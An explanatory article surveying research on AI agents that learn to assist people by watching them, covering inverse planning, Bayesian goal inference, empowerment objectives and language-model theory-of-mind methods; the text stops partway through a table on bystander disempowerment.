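# AI agents that learn to help others by watching them: methods, gains and safety risks

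## What does it mean for an AI agent to help another by watching it?

An AI agent is a program that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions. Some AI agents, called helpers here, learn to assist a person or another program by watching them work. The helper estimates what the observed agent, the person or program it watches, is trying to achieve without being told, then acts to make that easier. Research on helpers draws on robotics, machine learning and psychologists' models of how people infer each other's intentions.

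Suppose a robot is watching a woman set a table for dinner. She has put down two plates and is walking back to the cupboard. The robot could predict her next action, which will probably be to fetch the forks. It could copy her by putting down two plates of its own. Or it could help her, for example by bringing the glasses while she gets the forks.

*Watch-And-Help* (2020) turned scenes of this kind into a test for AI. The helper watches a simulated, human-like agent perform a household task once. It then joins the agent in a home that is new to the helper, where the two must finish the same task as fast as possible. Researchers still use tests derived from this one. In the version in *MindZero* (2026), the helper must keep revising its guess about the goal while the person works.

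### Predicting, copying and helping

Even predicting what a user will do next is hard. In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) recorded a month of phone use by 20 people, about 1,800 hours of screen time, and used an AI model to label more than 360,000 actions. They then trained a predictor to write out a user's next actions, and a second AI model scored each forecast from 0 to 1 against what the user did. About 17% of all forecasts scored 0.5 or better, compared with 26% of forecasts with high predictor confidence. These results are better than they sound, since a phone user could do any of thousands of things at a given moment.

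But even a perfect prediction of what a person will do doesn't determine how to help them. In an example from the same work, a user snoozes the alarm three times in a row, and a model might forecast a fourth snooze. Whether an assistant should press the button for them or turn on the lights depends on whether the person wants to be up by seven.

Copying is useful when a robot will later do the task alone, and a good deal of robot learning works this way. A robot that watched a woman set the table for two tonight could set it by itself tomorrow. But if it copied her tonight while she was setting the table, they would put out four plates for two people.

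A helper sometimes cannot imitate the agent it watches, because the two have different actions available. *Learning to Assist Agents by Observing Them* (Keurulainen, Westerlund and colleagues, 2021) uses a small grid world with a wall and four possible destinations. The observed agents are simple programs that can step in four directions or stay put, and each takes the shortest route to its own preferred destination. The helper cannot walk and can only decide whether to open a gap in the wall. Opening one carries a small penalty, so the helper has to work out where the agent is heading and whether the wall is in the way.

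*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about coding tools that autocomplete a programmer's text, arguing that an assistant's actions should complement the user's and not merely predict or replace them. The paper's assistant works in a version of the building game Minecraft. It digs out a foundation after the player marks the edge, and when the player starts a roof, it infers the structure and completes it while the player builds another part of the house.

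Helping and taking over are nearly the same in one case. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* that if the assistant can do everything the user can, and with almost no effort by comparison, it may as well do the whole job. It must still work out what the job is first, and it may find a way of doing it that the user never showed. They compare the assistant to a secretary, who learns the boss's habits in order to be useful and does not normally expect to replace the boss.

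A helper can also make the mistake of adopting a person's goals as its own. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that watches someone in the morning and learns that this person wants coffee. It would help no one for the robot to want coffee for itself. The paper instead gives the robot one fixed objective, to serve the person's goals, and has it learn those goals by watching.

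### Policies, trajectories and rewards

Three technical terms make these differences precise. A *policy* is an agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. The rule can involve chance. For example, when there are two plates on the table, the agent might fetch forks 70% of the time and glasses 30% of the time. A *trajectory* is a recorded sequence of situations and the actions the agent took in them, such as all the woman's trips between cupboard and table that evening. A *reward function* expresses numerically what an agent is trying to achieve. The woman's might add a point for each item in its proper place and subtract a small amount for each step she walks.

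In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, receives rewards, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward over time. Usually a programmer writes the reward function. But for a helper, the reward function that matters belongs to the agent it is helping, and the helper cannot look it up.

*Behaviour cloning* avoids this problem because it doesn't estimate the observed agent's goal. It uses pairs of situations and actions from recorded trajectories to train a model to take the action that the agent took in the same situation. The method is simple and works well as long as new situations resemble the recorded ones, but the model has little information about how to act in other situations. ALVINN, a neural network that steered a van in the late 1980s, learned from human drivers who never strayed far from the path, so the recordings held no examples of how to get back. In *Apprenticeship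 Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) compared several learners on a grid of 128 by 128 squares. The simplest imitator repeated the expert's move in any square where it had seen the expert, and moved at random everywhere else. It needed far more demonstrations to approach the expert's performance than a learner that tried to infer the rewards. A modern network would do better than random moves in unfamiliar situations, but it would still be guessing.

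*Inverse reinforcement learning* means working out which reward function would explain observed behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the problem for behaviour that is optimal. The main difficulty is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, someone who has set out two plates and two forks could be preparing dinner for two or be halfway through setting the table for four.

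Abbeel and Ng found a way to live with this ambiguity. They assumed that the reward in a situation s is a weighted sum of known features:

R(s) = w · φ(s)

Here φ(s) lists the relevant facts (for a driver, which lane the car is in and how close the next car is), and w is the weight that the expert puts on each. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Start with an arbitrary policy.
2. Find the weights on which the expert beats every policy collected so far by the widest margin.
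3. Use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, and add it to the collection.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the margin is negligible.

At that point, whatever the expert's true weights are, some policy in the collection performs nearly as well under those weights as the expert does. The algorithm guarantees only this performance, and may never recover the expert's actual reward function. That hardly matters for a learner that will take over the expert's job, but a helper has different actions available, so it needs the goal itself to be roughly right. Many helpers therefore consider several candidate goals and assign a probability to each.

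### Whom the helper watches, and whether they know

The observed agent may be a person, as with the phone users above, a program, as in the grid world with the wall, or a program that stands in for a person, as in *Watch-And-Help*. It may also be another AI system with its own policy, since the definitions require only that the observed agent act in situations. Simulated agents are convenient because the researcher knows their true goals and can check the helper's guesses against them. But they behave more consistently than people, who forget what they were doing and change their minds, so success in simulation is weaker evidence of how well a helper would work in a kitchen or office.

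Observed agents also differ in whether they know about the helper. The walkers in the grid world are unaware of it. Shaikh and colleagues recorded whatever their users naturally did, without setting them tasks. Abbeel and Ng instead used deliberate demonstrations, with one of the two researchers driving a simulated car for two minutes in a chosen style.

Fern and colleagues assume in their model that the user is oblivious to the assistant. This simplification did not fully hold in their own trials with 12 graduate students. In one game, the students moved through a grid of rooms while the assistant opened doors ahead of them. Some stuck to a fixed path whatever the assistant did, while others were more flexible.

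Someone who knows an agent is watching may also choose to teach it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that watching a person make coffee efficiently is a poor way to learn how to make it. A good teacher would stop to explain the steps and show where the spare coffee is. They treat this as an *assistance game*, in which the person and the agent share one goal that only the person knows at the start.

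### From apprentices to assistants

Early work mostly treated the watching agent as an apprentice. In the first half of the 1990s, researchers built software that learned to do a task alone by watching a user do it, and they judged the software by how quickly it came to imitate the user. The field's names came to include "apprenticeship learning", "learning by watching" and "imitation learning". With inverse reinforcement learning, the apprentice learned the expert's rewards instead of the expert's moves, but the aim was still for it to do the expert's task.

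A precise account of helping came from cognitive science. In 2009 Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder*, set out to explain how people can tell, from a few seconds of moving shapes, that one of them is helping another. Their model gives the social agent j this reward:

reward of j = ρ × (expected reward of i) − (cost of j's own action)

The number ρ measures how much agent j cares about the other agent, i. Agent j is a helper if ρ is positive and a hinderer if it is negative. The formula isn't limited to particular actions such as pushing, fetching or stepping aside, so any action counts as help if it raises i's expected reward by enough to justify the action's cost.

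In a test of the model, 20 adults watched short videos of a large and a small figure in a maze and judged whether the large one was trying to reach a flower, reach a tree, or help or hinder the small one. The videos showed 24 scenarios, each cut off at several points. The model inferred the most likely goal from the figures' movements. For helping, its judgements correlated with people's at 0.86, compared with 0.67 for a model that used only visual cues such as distance and change of speed. After the full videos, people and the model picked the same goal in 23 of the 24 scenarios.

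The formula captures efficient assistance better than kindness. In one video, the large figure nudges the small one a single step towards the flower and walks off. People saw this as help, but the model did not classify it that way, because the small figure was nearly there already and the nudge was hardly worth the effort. People also help with projects that they expect to fail, which the formula cannot explain.

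Fern and colleagues designed a watcher that helps the agent it observes, whereas the one in that study was a bystander who judged other agents. Their assistant sees the state of the world and every action of the user, but not the goal. After each of the user's actions, it picks the response that minimizes the user's expected effort, which may be to do nothing. They proved that finding the best response is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, so their assistant relies on short-sighted approximations.

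One of their applications shows how this differs from prediction. An existing program predicted which folder a user wanted and made three suggestions only once. The new assistant treated each of the user's clicks as further evidence of which folder they wanted. If the user ignored the suggestions and opened another folder, it suggested three different ones.

### Two safety worries

One worry about such systems is that the watcher will adopt the observed agent's goals or mistakes. Abbeel and Ng deliberately produced a mild form of this in their driving simulator. They demonstrated five driving styles, including a "nasty" one that meant hitting as many cars as possible, and the algorithm reproduced all five because it was designed to match the demonstrator. It inferred a negative weight on collisions for the careful driver (−0.08) and a positive one for the nasty driver (0.23). A third driver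 kept to the middle lane and ignored all other traffic. The inferred weight on collisions for that driver was close to zero, which fits this indifference, and the learned driver crashed almost as often as the demonstrator.

The other worry is that the helper misreads the goal and acts on its guess. In Minecraft, the assistant that Laidlaw and colleagues built sometimes makes a wall too high. This is easy to fix: the player breaks one block, and the assistant infers the right height and removes the other extra blocks. In a cooking game that Fern and colleagues used, the assistant could open cupboards, fetch ingredients, mix and heat, but the researchers did not let it pour anything into the bowl, because nobody can undo pouring. One version of this assistant tended to wait until a single recipe had become much more likely than the rest, and another stepped in sooner. The one that stepped in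 sooner saved the students more work, but neither version was allowed to take the irreversible step.

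## How can a helper work out what another agent wants?

The two cooking assistants differed in how sure they had to be of the recipe before helping. To measure how sure it is, a helper needs a probability for each recipe. The standard way to get these probabilities is *inverse planning*, which works backwards from what someone did to the goals that would have led them to do it.

### From actions to goals

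Take the woman setting the table again, and suppose she is laying it for either two people or four. The helper proceeds as follows:

1. List the goals she might have and give each one a *prior*, its probability before the helper has seen her do anything. Here each goal might get 1/2.
2. For each goal, plan as if the helper had that goal itself, to find out how useful each available action would be.
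3. Estimate how likely she would be to take the action that the helper just saw, if she had that goal. If she takes a third plate from the cupboard, that is likely if she is laying the table for four and unlikely if she is laying it for two.
4. Multiply each goal's prior by this likelihood, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. They serve as the priors for her next action.

Step 4 is Bayes' rule. In symbols:

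P(g | actions) = P(g) × P(actions | g) / Σ P(g′) × P(actions | g′)

The left side is the probability of goal g given the actions so far. P(g) is the prior, P(actions | g) is the likelihood, and the sum Σ runs over every goal g′ on the list.

Priors still matter once the helper has evidence. A helper that looked only at likelihoods might favour the goal of putting every object in the kitchen on the table, because that goal would explain almost any trip to the cupboard. *MindZero* uses a language model to assess which household goals are plausible, and a goal such as putting food in the dishwasher gets a low prior.

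Step 3 needs an assumption about how reliably people act on their goals. If the helper assumed that the woman always takes the best action, one absent-minded trip would rule out her real goal for good. Ullman and colleagues used a more forgiving rule in their model of helping and hindering, the *softmax* model:

P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, a, g))

Here s is the current situation, a is an action and g is a candidate goal. Q(s, a, g) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a now and then acts well for goal g. The function exp raises the number e, about 2.72, to the given power, so every value is positive and better actions get larger values. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To get probabilities, the helper computes exp(βQ) for every available action and divides each result by the total.

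β is the *rationality parameter*. At β = 0 the agent picks actions at random, so watching it reveals nothing about its goal. As β grows, the agent takes the best action more often. Ullman and colleagues set β to 2. In a later study of people guessing each other's goals, a value of 1 fit best, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because β multiplies Q, so its meaning depends on the units in which the reward is measured.

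### When is a guess good enough to act on?

Suppose someone is walking towards either A or B, and the helper gives each goal a prior probability of 1/2. Each step takes the walker towards one and away from the other. A step towards the walker's goal is worth 1 more than a step away from it.

With β = 2, a walker is exp(2) = 7.39 times as likely to step towards its goal as away from it. A walker heading for A therefore steps towards A with probability 7.39/8.39, or 0.88, and a walker heading for B does so with probability 0.12. After seeing one step towards A, the helper gives A a probability of 0.88. A second step multiplies the odds by 7.39 again, to about 55 to 1. With β = 0.5, each step multiplies the odds by only 1.65.

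| Assumed β | Probability of A after one step | Probability of A after two steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.73 |

Suppose helping saves the walker 3 steps if the guess is right and adds 6 if it is wrong. If p is the probability of A, helping with A saves 3p − 6(1 − p) steps on average, which is positive only when p is above 2/3. Watching the same walk, the helper that assumes β = 2 acts after one step, while the helper that assumes β = 0.5 waits for two.

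So a wrong β can make a helper act too soon or too late. If the walker's true β is 0.5 but the helper assumes 2, it acts after one step because it calculates an 88% chance of being right. The true chance is 62%, and its help adds 0.4 steps to the walker's route on average. In the opposite case, the helper waits when acting would have saved the walker 1.9 steps on average.

More generally, if a right guess saves b steps and a wrong one adds c, helping is worthwhile when p is above c/(b + c). In the example, if a wrong guess added 297 steps instead of 6, the helper would need to be 99% sure. This is one way to explain why Fern and colleagues did not let their assistant pour anything into the bowl. But waiting also has a drawback that the example leaves out, since the helper can no longer save the steps that the walker takes alone.

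### Why the exact calculation becomes too costly

The arithmetic is easy with two goals, but real tasks have far more. A goal for laying a table has to specify how many of each item go on it. With ten kinds of item and zero to four of each, there are nearly ten million possible goals. The helper also has to plan separately for each goal in step 2, which takes the most computation.

Many earlier methods did all this planning in advance, trying to work out the best action for every goal in every situation, including situations the agent would never reach. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested a method of this kind on a simulated computer network with about 10³⁰ possible states, where an attacker could have any of 20 goals. Three quarters of the way through an attack, the method ranked the right goal first only 5%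 of the time, no better than guessing.

Sequential Inverse Plan Search assumes that the observed agent plans a little way ahead, acts, and then plans again. Each of its hypotheses is a goal together with a partial plan for reaching it. As the agent acts, the method gives less weight to hypotheses whose plans don't match the agent's actions. It extends a plan only when the agent has reached the end of it or done something unexpected.

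On the network test, this method ranked the right goal first 87% of the time at the same stage. It took an average of 28 seconds per observed step, compared with nearly 18 minutes for the older method. In a small taxi world with 125 possible situations, planning everything in advance was much faster than the new method and, by the last quarter of the journey, also more accurate (92% against 67%). The new method is mainly useful when the world is too large to solve completely. Even then, 28 seconds per step is slow for a helper in a kitchen.

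Planning in short stretches still leaves a helper with too many goals to consider. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) estimate the computation required at roughly G × B × T, where G is the number of goals, B is the planning effort allowed per step, and T is the number of steps. They studied a game in which players watch someone stack lettered blocks and guess the word being spelled. A set of 9 to 11 blocks can spell between 150 and 800 English words.

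Their model considers only a few words at a time. It first completes partial words from letter statistics, much as a phone does, and then checks each suggestion by inverse planning. If someone puts an *i* on top of *n* and *k*, "pink" is an obvious guess. If they then put a *t* on top of the *p*, autocomplete would still suggest "pink", but someone trying to spell it would have no reason to bury the *p*, so the model drops the word.

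With at most 50 hypotheses, the model was about as accurate as an exact calculation over up to 807 words. It also matched the guesses of 100 human players slightly better than the exact calculation, so people may well use a similar shortcut.

### Networks that learn to predict agents

Instead of planning, a helper can also learn from many examples how agents tend to behave. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) built an early system of this kind, a neural network called ToMnet. One part summarizes an agent's past behaviour, another summarizes what the agent has done so far in the current task, and a third uses both summaries to predict what the agent will do next.

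In one experiment, agents with different preferences moved around a small grid containing four objects. After seeing a new agent complete a single task, ToMnet could predict its next move in another grid and which object it would take. The researchers then gave a fifth of the agents a large penalty for walking. If an agent had gone a long way to reach an object, ToMnet predicted that it would go for the same object again. If it had taken the nearest object, ToMnet predicted that it would generally take whatever was nearby next time. These predictions make sense because a long walk is better evidence of a preference than a short one.

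Once trained, such a network is fast because it doesn't have to plan for each goal. But ToMnet predicted best for the kinds of agent it had learned from. Training it on a mixture of two kinds let it handle both, but this helps less when a household robot meets someone unlike anyone in its training data. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) raises the further problem that deep networks may solve these tests with shortcuts. For example, a network might learn that agents usually take the nearest object and predict well until an agent wants something further away.

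### Language models that propose and score goals

Language models have learned a lot about why people do things, so they can suggest plausible goals without a hand-written list. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to propose a handful of goals and beliefs that fit the scene. The model also estimates the probabilities that Bayes' rule needs, such as how likely someone is to open the cabinet if she wants a book and thinks it is in there. *AutoToM* then combines the estimates with ordinary arithmetic.

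A helper should also consider what people believe, because they act on what they think is true. In one test story, a florist arranges a bouquet without knowing that a monkey has damaged the roses. AutoToM had to infer whether she believes the roses are fresh. It first left out her goal and her actions, and could only put the probability at 0.5. It then added both to its model, since someone trying to make a beautiful bouquet is unlikely to use roses she knows are damaged. The program adds such details only when they reduce its uncertainty enough to justify the extra computation.

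AutoToM averaged 81% across five sets of questions about what people think and want when it used OpenAI's GPT-4o, compared with 63% for GPT-4o alone. But the language model sometimes generates irrelevant hypotheses, and its probability estimates can be inaccurate when several hypotheses are similar.

*Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) introduces ThoughtTracing, a method that keeps four hypotheses written as ordinary sentences. After each action, a language model rates how likely the action would be under each hypothesis, using six options from "very likely (around 90%)" to "very unlikely (below 10%)". When a few hypotheses dominate, the method copies the likely ones and drops the rest. It rewords the hypotheses if they become too similar.

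ThoughtTracing worked better for beliefs than for goals. On questions about a person searching a home for an object, GPT-4o with ThoughtTracing answered 78% of belief questions correctly but only 38% of goal questions. Each question had two options, so 38% is worse than guessing. Kim and colleagues found a typical error that helps explain the low score. When the person kept coming across an object and leaving it where it was, the language model often concluded that the person was looking for it. Inverse planning leads to the opposite conclusion, because someone who wanted the object would have picked it up the first time.

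*MindZero* tested both methods with more recent language models, though newer ones have since replaced them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two sets of questions, where each question again has two options.

| Language model and setting | Alone | With ThoughtTracing | With AutoToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, household | 65.0 | 68.0 | 76.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, household | 67.2 | 72.3 | 80.2 |
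| GPT-5.2, grid world | 50.7 | 57.3 | 57.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, grid world | 68.0 | 64.0 | 47.0 |

In the household, both methods helped both models, and AutoToM helped more. In the grid world, both methods improved GPT-5.2's guesses but made Gemini 3 Flash's worse. The grid-world comparison is imperfect because the models alone saw a picture of the grid, while the two methods worked from a written description. Still, adding explicit hypotheses to a language model doesn't always improve its guesses.

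It also takes much more computation. With a small open model on the household questions, AutoToM used about 16 times as much as the model alone, and ThoughtTracing used about 27 times as much. The researchers judged both too slow to assist someone in real time. MindZero instead trains a small model to write out several goals and their probabilities in one go.

Sometimes the helper can use a person's words as well as their actions. In *Theory of Mind in Action*, Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025) gave language models 20 scenarios in which a simulated person moves through a maze and gives an instruction that may be unclear. In one, the person stops beside a red door and asks for the red key. To reach the gem behind it, the person must also get through a yellow door, so the helper should bring both keys. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as 52 human participants, although the models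 had seven worked examples to learn from and the people had only two. The models gave a plan and an explanation, but to apply a threshold such as 2/3, a helper would also need the probability that it had read the person's goal correctly.

### Why a helper should keep several goals open

A helper that tracks several goals can look for actions that would be useful under more than one of them. It can score each action by its average value:

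value of a = Σ P(g) × V(a, g)

V(a, g) is how much action a would help if the goal were g. In the walking example, the helper that assumes β = 0.5 gives A a probability of 0.73 after two steps, so helping with A would save 0.6 steps on average. If it could instead open a door that saves the walker 1 step on the way to either place, that would be the better choice for now. The helper that assumes β = 2 expects to save 1.9 steps by helping with A after the first step, so it should help with A then.

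Early evidence can also be misleading. In some rounds of the block game, the opening moves suggested the wrong word because the player was only moving blocks out of the way. People tended to stick with their first guesses, and so did the model when it tracked only two words. When it tracked more words, it mostly avoided this because it also proposed new ones at every step. Sequential Inverse Plan Search can similarly bring back a dropped goal if the agent later seems to be getting close to it. In MindZero's household tests, keeping only one guess cut the time saved by nearly half.

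None of this helps if the real goal isn't among the candidates. Bayes' rule rescales the candidates' probabilities to add up to 1, so a missing goal's share goes to the others. If the walker is heading for a third place, C, just beyond A, a helper that considers only A and B will be 98% sure of A after two steps. A partial remedy is to include "something else" as a candidate, with a prior large enough that a couple of steps can't rule it out.

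## Can a helper learn to assist without ever being told the goal?

A helper can learn by trial and error which of its actions help, without starting from a list of possible goals. Keurulainen and colleagues trained a helper this way in the grid world where it can open a gap in a wall.

The grid is 7 squares by 7, and each trial puts the walker, the L-shaped wall and the four destinations in random places. There are four types of walker, one for each destination. A trial has two stages:

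1. The helper watches the first four steps of four separate walks by the same walker, each in a different layout.
2. The walker starts from a random square in a new layout. The helper sees where everything is and decides, once, whether to open the gap.

The walker loses a point for every step and gains one for arriving. The helper gets the same reward as the walker, minus a point if it opens the gap, so opening it is worthwhile only when it saves the walker more than one step.

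The helper is a neural network with two parts. The first part compresses the four walks into two numbers, and the second uses those numbers and the new layout to decide about the gap. The researchers didn't specify what the two numbers should represent, but when they plotted the numbers, walkers with the same destination clustered together. The network had learned to sort walkers by goal because doing so earned it more reward.

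In this version, the researchers trained both parts together using the helper's reward ("end to end"). They also tried training the first part beforehand on recordings of unassisted walkers, either to predict the walker's next step or to name the walker's destination. For the destination task, they supplied the correct answers during this early training only. The table gives the average return, which is the helper's total reward per trial.

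| Helper | Average return |
|---|---|
| Gap always closed | −5.85 |
| Gap always open | −5.19 |
| Decides without watching | −4.82 |
| Watches, trained end to end | −4.66 |
| Watches, practised predicting steps | −4.59 |
| Watches, practised naming destinations | −4.59 |
| Knows the destination | −4.48 |
| Best possible policy | −4.47 |

A helper that never watches the walker does quite well. If all four destinations are beyond the wall, it should open the gap, and if they are all on the walker's side, it should leave the gap closed. This alone achieves about three quarters of the improvement that the best possible policy makes over keeping the wall closed. Watching makes up 46% of the remaining shortfall in returns when the helper learns end to end, and 66% when it has practised first. The gain is small in absolute terms, at most 0.23 points, or about a quarter of a step per walk.

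The two kinds of practice did equally well, which is encouraging because recordings of what people do are much easier to get than recordings labelled with what they wanted. Practice also made training faster and the results more consistent across runs.

Making a single yes-or-no decision is much simpler than helping in a kitchen. The walkers never respond to the helper, and the helper has met all four types of walker in training. The helper never sees the walker's destination, but its training still depends on it, because the simulator uses the destination to award points. With a real person, someone would have to report after each trial whether the person got what they wanted. Training took 60,000 updates, each on a batch of 256, and few people would give that much feedback.

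*Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (Woodward, Finn and Hausman, 2019) describes a helper that spends ten steps collecting fruit with a partner. Only the partner knows which fruit, lemons or plums, earns a point and which loses one. The researchers trained the helper and an artificial partner together on many such games, then put a person in the partner's place. The helper gets no feedback during a game, so it has to work out the right fruit from the person's movements while collecting fruit itself.

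Ten people averaged 4.2 points with the helper and 3.8 alone. In 12% of games, the helper collected only the wrong fruit. In the other games, people averaged 4.7 points with it, about the same as the artificial partner. So the helper could coordinate with people well enough but lost points mainly by misreading what they wanted. Its training reward also depended on the hidden goal.

### Rewarding a helper for giving others more options

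If the helper is not told the goal during training either, it needs a reward that can be calculated without knowing the goal. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) reward the helper for increasing the observed agent's options. Opening a door for someone, for example, is useful for most things they might want to do next. They also cite a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues showing that, in certain environments, the best policy for most reward functions keeps more options open.

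They measure options in three ways:

- *Discrete choice* is the number of situations the agent could be in after n steps.
- *Entropic choice* also takes into account how likely each situation is. It is the entropy H = −Σ P(s) log₂ P(s), where P(s) is the probability of being in situation s after n steps.
- *Immediate choice* is the entropy of the agent's very next action. It equals entropic choice for n = 1 if every action leads to a different situation.

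An agent that is equally likely to end up in any of four rooms has an entropic choice of 2 bits. If it goes to one room 97% of the time and to each of the others 1% of the time, its entropic choice drops to about 0.24 bits, although its discrete choice is four in both cases. Entropic choice leaves out variety caused by the helper's own movements, because otherwise the helper could raise its reward by wandering about.

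Immediate choice is by far the easiest measure to calculate, but a decisive person can score low on it despite having many options. An example is someone who could go anywhere in a building but heads straight for the coffee machine.

The first tests used small grids. In one, an apple lies behind a door that stays open only while the helper stands on a switch. Helpers that looked far enough ahead learned to stand there and let the other agent through. In another, the apple lies in a dead end, and the other agent can fetch it without help. Some helpers that looked only a short way ahead blocked the agent from reaching the apple because it would have few options in the dead end. Helpers that looked further ahead and gave enough weight to later options stayed out of the way.

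The second environment was a foraging game in which two agents could pick an apple only by standing on different sides of it at the same time. A helper rewarded for the other agent's immediate choice became about as good a partner as one that received the other agent's own reward.

The third was a game of tag in which three helpers protected an agent from its pursuers. The pursuers caught the agent 7.6 times per episode when it had no helpers, 6.9 times when the helpers shared its reward, and 2.9 times when the helpers' reward was the agent's immediate choice. The researchers suggest that immediate choice worked better because the agent's options change all the time, which gives the helpers much more feedback than a reward that changes only when a pursuer catches the agent.

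However, in both games the researchers calculated immediate choice directly from the observed agent's policy, which already reflects what the agent wants. A helper in an office couldn't look up a person's policy and would have to estimate it by watching them, so it would again face the difficulty of predicting what people will do.

### From options to control

Having many possible futures is not the same as being able to choose between them. Suppose a woman gets into a lift in a building with four floors, and the lift takes her to a random floor whichever button she presses. She could end up on any of the four, but she has no control over which. *Empowerment*, a measure that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, allows for this:

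empowerment = H(S) − H(S | A)

Here S is the future situation and A is what the person does. The first term is the uncertainty about the future, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once we know what the person did. In the broken lift both are 2 bits, so her empowerment is zero. In a working lift the second term is zero, so her empowerment is 2 bits if she is equally likely to press any button. The original definition takes the highest value over all the ways the person could act. Much recent work on helpers instead uses *effective empowerment*, which depends on how the person actually behaves.

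*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) compared this approach with goal inference. In one test, four heavy blocks trap a simulated person at the centre of a grid, and the helper can move the blocks. With two candidate goals, one of them right, the goal-inference helper got the person to the goal every time, in 2.6 steps on average. Its success rate fell to 55% when the right goal was missing from the list, and to 50% when every square was a candidate. The empowerment helper always succeeded, but the person took 4.8 steps on average.

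Goal inference failed when the helper put a block on the square the person wanted to reach. The person then stood beside the block and waited, which gave the helper no further evidence about the goal. A helper that increases empowerment would move the block away, so Du and colleagues suggest combining the two methods. They also tested a simplified version of empowerment with people who shared control of a simulated lunar lander with an assistant. The assistant learned to steady the craft, and people landed it successfully more often.

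Du and colleagues' method depends heavily on its settings, though. Franzmeyer and colleagues tested it on the door and the dead end with three look-ahead lengths. It opened the door with one length and avoided the dead end with another, but no length worked for both.

Simulating many possible futures also becomes impractical in complex worlds. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) instead trained neural networks to estimate how much a person's current action affects what happens later. They tested this in the cooking game Overcooked, with a simulated cook that imitates human players. In a cramped kitchen, the cook and helper together scored 91 with this method and 69 when the helper moved at random. They did worse than that when the helper inferred the cook's rewards (39) or used the method from *AvE* (5).

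Myers and colleagues also prove a link between empowerment and what people want:

average reward ≥ (e/β) × √(effective empowerment)

Here e and β, the rationality parameter, are the same as in the softmax model. So raising a person's empowerment raises the minimum reward they can expect on average. The proof assumes that the helper looks far enough ahead, that every situation is reachable, and that the person's goals are spread evenly over everything they could conceivably want. The last assumption is strong, because people want some things much more often than others. A guarantee about the average goal also may not hold for the particular goal a person has.

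### A coding assistant that knows when to stop

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied empowerment to language models in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. Coding assistants often start a suggestion well and then write something the programmer didn't intend, so the researchers trained an assistant to complete only the predictable part. They reasoned that typing predictable code gives a programmer little influence over how the program turns out. The assistant should therefore write that code and leave the next real decision to the programmer.

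The method needs only finished programs. It cuts a program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate the probability of each following piece of text. The assistant then learns to write the longest stretch whose combined probability stays above a cutoff. Suppose the next four pieces have probabilities of 95%, 95%, 90% and 30%. Multiplying them in turn gives combined probabilities of 95%, 90%, 81% and 24%, so with a cutoff of 80% the assistant learns to write the first three pieces and stop.

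Eighteen people tried the assistant on short programming problems and compared it with the same model without the training, which was limited to 20 pieces of text per suggestion. The cutoff was much looser this time, at about 6%, because pilot participants had liked that version.

| | Trained to empower | Untrained, with length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
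| Share accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

Fourteen of the 18 participants said they would rather use the trained assistant. Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, but that result could easily be due to chance. Participants still rejected more than 90% of each assistant's suggestions, and the study used only two problems, both of the kind used in programming competitions.

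The assistant that Ellis and colleagues trained is closer to prediction than the idea of empowerment suggests. It writes what the user was about to write anyway, whereas the Minecraft helper finished the roof while the player built something else. It adds a rule for when to stop, which needs no feedback from users. Even the programs in the training data came from another language model.

### When more options are the wrong kind of help

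People often want to give up options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has far fewer places to go on holiday. An assistant that tried to maximize the family's options might get in the way of having the child. The helper that blocked the dead end made the same mistake on a smaller scale.

People can also have more options than they can handle. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure of a person's power that allows for this:

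power = log₂ Σ C(g)²

C(g) is the person's chance of achieving goal g, discounted for delay, and the sum runs over all the goals they might have. Someone certain to achieve any of four goals they choose has 2 bits of power. If each attempt succeeds only half the time, their power falls to 0 bits, the same as for someone who is certain to achieve one goal and can achieve no others.

Suppose a helper is choosing how many items to put on a menu. A longer menu is more likely to include what the person wants, but it also gives them more chances to pick the wrong thing. If β is 2, Heitzig and Potham's formula gives a best length of about six, and the person picks the item they want 60% of the time. If 20 items were available, a helper that simply maximized the number of options would offer them all, and the person would pick the one they want only 28% of the time.

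### What happens to everyone else

A helper that gives one person more options may take options away from someone else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using small grids with a user, an assistant and a bystander. The assistant's reward depends only on the user. The bystander counts as disempowered if it has less effective empowerment than it would with an assistant that acts at random. The researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four sets of abilities, and trained assistants either to increase the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander was disempowered.

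| What the assistant can do | Increases user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
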